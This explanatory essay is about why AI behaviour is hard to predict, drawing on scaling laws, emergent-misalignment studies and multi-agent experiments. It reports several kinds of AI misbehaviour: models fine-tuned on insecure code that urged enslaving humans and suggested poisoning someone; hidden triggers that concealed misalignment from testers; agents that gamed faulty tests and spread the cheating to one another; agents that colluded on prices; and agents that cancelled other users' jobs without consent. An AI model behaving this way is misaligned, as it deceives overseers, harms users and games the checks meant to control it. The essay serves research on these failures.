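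Outside knowledge can narrow the possibilities. Arbital notes that the argument may fail in a very simple, closed setting where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. The laws of nature also limit any system, however clever. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that we can be fairly sure no intelligence will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

### Small failures that combine

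Even if every AI system were simple enough to understand by itself, many of them together might not be. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow thought that some accidents were inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling leaves little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading.

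Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though he expected them to be rare.

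*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI has many of the features of a complex system, one whose many parts interact in ways that are not simple. These features include abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow, feedback loops, and cascades, in which damage to a few parts spreads to many others. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet, which can cause further power cuts. An AI system that controls a data centre's water supply could similarly disrupt the computers that other AI systems run on. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds that a system does not always produce a good result even when each part behaves well.

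A hypothetical example shows how a small change can alter the result. Suppose 100 people keep their savings in a small bank, and each has an agent that withdraws the money once a certain number of other agents, its threshold, have done so. One agent has a threshold of 0 and withdraws immediately, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first withdrawal triggers the second, which triggers the third, until all 100 agents have withdrawn.

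If one agent's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first agent still withdraws, but nobody follows because no agent now has a threshold of 1.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | Agents that withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Same, but one agent changes from 50 to 51 | 49.51 | 50 |
| Same, but one agent changes from 1 to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |

A forecaster who knew only the average threshold could not predict whether the bank would have a quiet day or collapse. Testing the agents separately would not help either, since 99 of them would do nothing. Someone with the full list of thresholds could work out the result in a minute, but the list is hard to get and hard to keep up to date while owners change the agents' instructions.

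The bank could also make the outcome less sensitive by requiring a day's notice for withdrawals, to give itself time to reassure people. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make a similar objection to Perrow in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing that engineers usually choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. *Accidents, Normal* partly agrees, noting that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become less so.

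Leveson and colleagues also point out that Perrow's classification is a poor guide to actual accident rates. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining, which Perrow rated as less complex and less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. The airliner record is strong evidence because there are so many flights, but the nuclear weapons record is much weaker. If each year is treated as an independent test, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the annual probability of an accidental detonation at about 5% after 60 years without one. Perrow also expected such accidents to be rare.

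For AI, the choice of design probably matters more. Companies could add delays, set spending limits for agents, or use several different models so that one flaw does not affect everything. They may not want to, because loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, as Leveson and colleagues acknowledge.

Forecasters can sometimes predict a system's large-scale behaviour without tracking every part. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that simpler models could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some physical processes whose details can be predicted only by simulating every step. Experiments are needed to test whether this also works for large groups of AI agents.

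### People who react

A forecast can change what it predicts, and this can break forecasters' usual assumption that the future will resemble the past. Kolt and colleagues give the example of software that predicts house prices. Buyers and sellers use the predictions to decide what to offer. Their offers change the prices, and the new prices affect the next predictions. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020.

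A reaction of this kind does not always make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose a company publishes how many wrong medical answers its chatbot gives in every 10,000. A low figure encourages people to ask harder questions, so the chatbot makes more mistakes. If the company publishes the figure *f*, the true rate becomes

12 − *f*/2

If the company publishes 2, the true rate rises to 11. If it then publishes 11, people become more careful and the rate falls to 6.5. If it keeps publishing the latest rate, the figures settle at 8, the only forecast that stays correct after people read it. A company that knew how people would react could have published 8 at the start.

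If people react four times as strongly, the true rate becomes 24 − 2*f*. A forecast of 8 would still be correct, but the company can no longer find it by updating. Starting from 7, it would get 10, then 4, then 16, each further from 8 than the last. Whether past data is useful therefore depends on how strongly people react, which the company may not know until it has published a forecast.

Attackers are harder to account for because they want the forecast to be wrong. If a company announces which jailbreaks its chatbot resists, attackers will try others, much as Pérez-Acle's programs run the checker and then do the opposite. But real attackers have limited time and skill, so a company can still usefully forecast how much effort an attack will take.

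Companies react too. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If developers train a model to do well on a safety benchmark, its score may rise much faster than its safety. A forecast based on how scores matched behaviour in earlier models would then be too optimistic about the new one.

A system's outputs can also change the data that later systems learn from. Kolt and colleagues warn that errors could build up as developers train new models on text from older ones. Recommendation systems have a similar problem on a shorter timescale. They suggest more of what people have already chosen, which strengthens the preferences they are meant to predict.

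### Measuring predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes treating predictability as something developers can measure and improve. It mainly suggests predicting whether a system will do its job well and safely, rather than predicting everything it will do. For example, a company that wants an original marketing speech would want to know whether it will be offensive, but doesn't need to know the exact words beforehand.

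In the paper's example, six self-driving systems each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads, another fails in fog, and others fail in no obvious pattern. A passenger can use the first system safely by avoiding winding roads, even though its average success rate is no better than the others'. The paper calls the conditions in which a system should work its validity envelope.

To measure unpredictability, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the smallest average error that any predictor can achieve within a fixed budget of computing power, data or other resources. In simplified form,

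*Q* = min E[*S*(*p*, *v*)]

Here *v* is what happens, *p* is the predictor's forecast, *S* is the error, E is the average over cases, and "min" means choosing the best predictor the budget allows. One common choice for *S* is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, even the best forecaster has an average score of 0.21, and a bigger budget cannot reduce this because the outcome is partly random.

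The results so far are promising but old. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to predict which data-tidying tasks would defeat GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model from 2020. By skipping tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. In another experiment, researchers predicted whether AI agents would complete navigation tasks in a virtual environment. Predictions based on each agent's average success rate had a Brier score of 0.176. Adding three facts about the task, such as the distance to the reward, gave a fairly small improvement, to 0.154.

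A system that always fails is easy to predict, so developers have to balance predictability against performance. They might sometimes choose a slightly weaker model whose failures they can foresee. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also reports that people are poor at spotting a model's errors, even though human judgements of a question's difficulty are a good guide to where errors occur. A separate predictor could use that pattern to anticipate errors.

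These predictors learn from past cases, so they have the same weakness as other forecasts when users or attackers change their behaviour.

### Impossible or only expensive

Some limits on prediction hold regardless of a forecaster's resources. No one can build a checker that correctly judges the behaviour of every possible program when programs may run indefinitely. No one can predict, unaided, every decision of a system that makes better decisions than they do. No one can publish a forecast that will stay true if an opponent is willing and able to make it false. Companies and governments don't need these abilities, because they mostly need to know how often a particular system will cause a particular harm and roughly how severe that harm could be.

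For that purpose, the main obstacle is the amount of testing and data required, which can be so large that forecasting is impossible in practice. No one can check 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, for example. Forecasting a cascade may require details about every participant, and forecasting people's reactions requires new data each time they adapt. Developers can reduce these requirements by limiting how long agents run, slowing the spread of failures and using systems only in conditions where their errors are predictable.

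## Experiments that enlarge the model

Researchers can forecast a large model's results from those of smaller models, then compare the forecast with what the large model actually does. These forecasts are very accurate for one overall measure of a model's quality, fairly accurate for scores on many standard tests, and much less accurate for how the model behaves.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

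A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to model scale and the amount of training data. The most widely used one is

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *C*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to results from small models. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger roughly halves the term *A*/*N*ᵅ.

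*Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports this kind of regularity in perplexity, a measure closely related to loss, across more than seven orders of magnitude.

Particular abilities can improve much less regularly as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, gives the example of GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge where guessing scores 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the 280-billion version scored 60%.

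As a model gets larger, its performance on one task can change quickly while its average performance across tasks changes smoothly, because each task is a tiny part of everything the model does. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. In their experience, sudden jumps happened in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

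Researchers have also shown that a model can have an ability nobody has looked for. They gave language models descriptions of defendants from Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The model was also biased. When the description included race, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

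Ganguli and colleagues built a policy argument on this contrast. Scaling laws let a company estimate what a better model will cost, which makes the investment less risky. But the company can't list in advance what the model will be able to do, or what people will ask of it. They therefore expected more and more developers to build and release large models without knowing the consequences, and this is largely what has happened since. Their proposals included:

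- public computing facilities, so that academics could study large models too (training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, against $5 billion to build the Large Hadron Collider);
- more red-teaming, with prizes for people who find repeatable ways to break a system;
- evaluation tools that search for new abilities as well as measuring known ones;
- giving outsiders a say in decisions to release models;
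- research into whether anything gives warning of a jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concludes that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 examples in the 2022 paper's appendix.

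*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) raises the main objection, which is that the way researchers score a test can produce the jump. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of mistakes | Chance of completing the task |
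|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

If the share of correct steps rose steadily from 80% to 99%, someone who recorded only completed tasks would see the ability appear suddenly.

The same reasoning accounts for some of GPT-3's jump in addition. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, accuracy per digit rose from less than 22% to 43% to 93%. That is still steep, but the 13-billion-parameter version no longer looks barely able to add. The 2025 survey notes that Wei and colleagues themselves thought the choice of measure might explain part of the effect. It also cites work in which Steinhardt found emergent abilities even with continuous measures, so scoring probably doesn't explain all of them.

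The objection helps forecasters, who can track accuracy per step and use it to calculate the success rate on a whole task. But a small error in the per-step figure becomes a large error in the result. On a 20-step task, a forecaster who expected 97% accuracy per step when it was actually 99% would predict 54% success instead of 82%. The jump in task success can also matter in practice, even if accuracy per step improves smoothly. A cyberattack that needs 20 correct steps does no damage if the attacker's AI model usually gets 18 of them right, but it may do a great deal once the model gets all 20 right.

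The way multiple-choice tests are scored also makes results harder to predict from model scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. To score a question, researchers take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, convert it into a probability, compare it with the probabilities of the wrong answers listed, and mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these steps progressively weaken the link between the result and model scale.

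The damage comes from the comparison with specific wrong answers. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the closest wrong answer is Sydney. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | Right |
| Medium | 10% | 12% | Wrong |
| Large | 40% | 8% | Right |

The probability of the correct answer rises with each increase in model size, but the score falls and then recovers. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to predict how much probability the model gives to Sydney, a wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues think it might be possible to find scaling laws for wrong answers.

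### Predicting scores from small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, from much smaller ones. They trained 16 models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the same mix of data, using about 1% of the computing power needed for the two targets. They then made each forecast in two steps:

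1. Use a scaling law to predict the target's loss on the correct answers to a particular test.
2. Use an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into a score, because weak models score at chance and strong ones approach 100%.

On four of the eight tests, including MMLU, the forecasts were within about 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The largest error was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where Bhagia and colleagues predicted that the larger model would score 52.7% and it scored 63.8%. For a dangerous ability, underestimating is worse than overestimating, because the developer would release a more capable model than it expected.

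Even these results depended on choosing suitable tests. Bhagia and colleagues left out two because the small models didn't improve steadily on them. They also scored each answer's text separately, as in the Canberra example, instead of asking the model to choose a letter from A to D. Models can't do the lettered version until they have several billion parameters, so the small models would have given almost no information about it.

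Later methods have produced better forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores from earlier scores and detailed losses, without assuming a particular curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were absent from its training data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that, on several popular benchmarks, a simple formula could predict scores directly from the training budget if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed the same.

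These successes do not extend to every task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. The paper's own experiments concern loss, and explain why researchers often fail to find scaling laws in small models. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 they found an accurate one, starting from models of just 4 million parameters.

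That law predicted the loss of models about ten times larger. For models larger than that, estimates from different samples of the same experiment diverged widely. But companies want to use small models to predict ones hundreds or thousands of times larger.

Changing the training data causes another difficulty. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities when they are trained on the same data. If the data changes, this no longer holds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in ability. A developer that improves its data for each new model therefore can't simply reuse the old relationship between loss and ability.

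### Bad code and bad conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The examples gave no indication that the code was insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but also said that AI should enslave humans. When a researcher typed that they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means conduct or goals that conflict with what developers or users want, and this case was emergent because the bad conduct was unrelated to the content of the training examples.

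After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The lower figure better indicates how common the problem was, because the researchers picked the small set to show interesting behaviour. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

*Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, in The Decoder, describes comparisons that help show what caused the effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. There was little misalignment with only 500 different examples. Another version of the model wrote insecure code only when the user's text contained a particular trigger. It gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester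 who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Hardly anyone seems to have expected these results. Betley told Quanta Magazine that the finding was "totally accidental". Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they found various experimental results. The researchers rated the real ones "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the results, but they don't show what probability the researchers would have given beforehand.

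OpenAI researchers soon showed that broad misalignment did not require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set of advice caused broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a company is less likely to notice subtle errors in its data.

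More realistic training had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

They also reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. Developers should be careful about relying on such a quick fix. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to restore good behaviour almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in reply length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

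### Predicting where misalignment will spread

Emergent misalignment may be more predictable than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal activity on each prompt was to its activity on the planned training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had an AI judge rate its answers.

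Prompts closer to the training examples drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the prompts perfectly. For the original models it was −0.07. Li and colleagues reported results from each model's best-performing layer, which makes the correlation look stronger, but many other layers showed the same pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

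A developer could use this method to choose which questions to ask the model after fine-tuning. It is less useful for deciding whether a new dataset is dangerous, because Li and colleagues used datasets that earlier researchers had already found to cause misalignment. The method also forecasts from the same model the developer is about to fine-tune, so it doesn't show whether a small model can be used to forecast the behaviour of a large one.

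### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

The first experiments suggested that larger models were more vulnerable. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, gave none unless the researchers specifically asked for code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), both larger studies, disagree about whether this pattern is general.

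| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Domingues and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o and 12 open models | 8 open models |
| Largest open model | 671 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Training data | Insecure code, then reckless medical advice | 13 datasets |
| Effect of model size | Larger models did worse (correlation 0.67 for code, 0.90 for medicine) | No clear relationship |

The findings conflict partly because the researchers tested different ranges of model size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues tested no models that large. After training on insecure code, their models also gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most researchers use.

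The studies conflict more over other kinds of training data. To compare behaviours that were common before fine-tuning with ones that were rare, Domingues and colleagues measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 50% to 75%, Δ is 0.5. The average Δ across eight behaviours and all the datasets was highest for a 14-billion-parameter model, at 0.57, and was 0.31 for a 70-billion-parameter model. It was only 0.001 for a 27-billion-parameter model, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual design unchanged. The 14-billion-parameter model had also lost some general ability, so part of its high average may reflect incompetence.

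Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight usual questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code barely affected answers to the usual questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. A developer could correctly extrapolate the usual rate from small models to large ones and still miss a change like this.

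The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. Stopping early did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier in training.

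### From small models to large ones

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a large model on a new dataset and tries the data on a small model first. With Betley's insecure code, a trial on GPT-4o mini would have shown almost no misalignment, and the company would then have produced a misaligned GPT-4o. A trial that finds little misalignment in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. A bad result is a more useful warning, but it can overstate the problem in a larger model from another family, as the 14-billion-parameter model's high score shows.

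It is hard to say how much of this is due to size, because these studies mostly compared finished models that also differed in training data and design. In a better experiment, modelled on the method of Bhagia and colleagues, researchers would train models of many sizes on the same data, fine-tune them all in the same way, and forecast the behaviour of the largest before testing it. None of the studies of emergent misalignment described here did this. They also ran each experiment very few times. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on each dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein did so twice, and Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned in only one of its two runs, so a single trial can mislead a developer even when it uses the full-size model.

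These experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures, because the misalignment they found was common. At a rate of 5.9%, asking fifty questions like those in Betley's larger set would have had about a 95% chance of exposing it. The hard part was thinking of the right questions. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers became suspicious when the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. They then asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. It gave disturbing answers only when they moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. A developer who tested only whether the model refused dangerous requests might well have passed it.

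Most of the evidence also comes from single replies to short prompts. We can infer little from it about what a misaligned model would do as an agent with tools and hours to work, or how other agents would respond.

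## Experiments that multiply the agents

A company might test one AI agent, find that it behaves well, and then run a thousand copies that can see one another's work. To find out how well such a test predicts the group's behaviour, researchers keep the model the same and change the number of agents, or what each agent sees of the others. In most of these experiments, an ordinary test of one agent predicted the group's behaviour poorly, though sometimes a better-chosen test of one agent predicted it well.

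### Conventions and prices

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. Each turn paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five turns but were not told that they belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

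Groups also favoured particular letters, even when their individual members did not. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier turns chose between Q and M in 10,000 trials and picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. Groups of these agents still tended to settle on M.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how the agents responded to particular histories. After a match, agents almost always kept their letter, and after one mismatch they almost always switched. After two mismatches, they returned to M more often than to Q. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, but an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. The bias was therefore in the model from the start, but testing a lone agent did not reveal it because the agent's memory was empty.

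Agents that always used the other letter could overturn a settled convention. Depending on the model and the letter, they had to make up from 2% to 67% of the group, so a threshold measured on one model is little help in predicting another model's.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs competing in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not communicate. They learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which made undercutting unprofitable. Sara Fish and colleagues later found that language-model agents also set high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high. Testing one pricing agent against fixed prices would miss this, because the high price depends on how rivals respond.

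Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, so we can't use these studies to estimate how often real shoppers overpay. But the conditions for collusion already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, notes that major retailers use systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors.

### Cheating that spreads

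*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code around the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

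About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some problems may have tempted more agents than others, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that the record caused the cheating. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and varied one thing at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat had a large effect on three models:

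| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The gap between the 44% and the 7% for agents working alone came largely from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A test of one agent with the team's exact instructions would have shown that the wording rather than teamwork caused most of the difference.

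Catching the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway. Rejected code still shows how to pass the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Some of the cheating may not have been copied,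 because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the results from the first problem would have been a very poor forecast of the second.

Results also differed between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, so a large network of such agents could produce a first cheat, though other agents running the same model might not copy it.

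### Work that nobody checks

A team of agents can be less safe than its members even if none of them breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided a program among eight programmers. They ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models, and every agent in a team used the same model.

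In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if all 27 had sepsis, the average cost would be $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

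Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted the sepsis result from the recommender result, or assumed that a better model would make a safer team.

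Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else when others could deal with it. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the recommender. The 84% may be too high because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

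The table shows how much better several set-ups did than the ordinary team on the sepsis task, taking all five models together.

| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with a safety document and a safety lead | 31.8 |

The safety lead was a programmer with authority to change any part of the program, and the document was a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The results of using the lead alone varied across models, and the gain from the group chat could have been chance. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.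 Naming one agent worked better, just as a bystander is more likely to call an ambulance when singled out.

### One agent for each person

Those teams shared a goal. Agents that meet in a booking system or a shared budget often work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models in each of four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, when the separate agents could send one another messages:

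| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

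The fourth setting was group food orders and travel bookings, where a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The groups failed in different ways on different tasks. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share that acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen, although the larger groups also had different scenarios. With the food orders and bookings, the agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases the request had not reached its working text when it committed.

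Paliskara and colleagues also found that GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a company that measured only total output would have counted the interference as an improvement.

The remedies differed by setting. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 71% to 95%. For food orders and bookings, the researchers reran failed cases, and 46% succeeded with no changes. Allowing only a lead agent to check out raised that to just 47%, while blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73%.

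A single agent acting for everyone is a demanding standard, because it has all the information in one place. Rival companies are unlikely to agree to share one. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the models could do much better on the same requests.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

In a group, some of each agent's inputs come from other agents, and a test of one agent may have included nothing like them. A group can also fail when every agent does its own part properly, because the parts fit together badly. And a request that is harmless from one agent can cause trouble when many make it at once, as with the ticket-buying agents.

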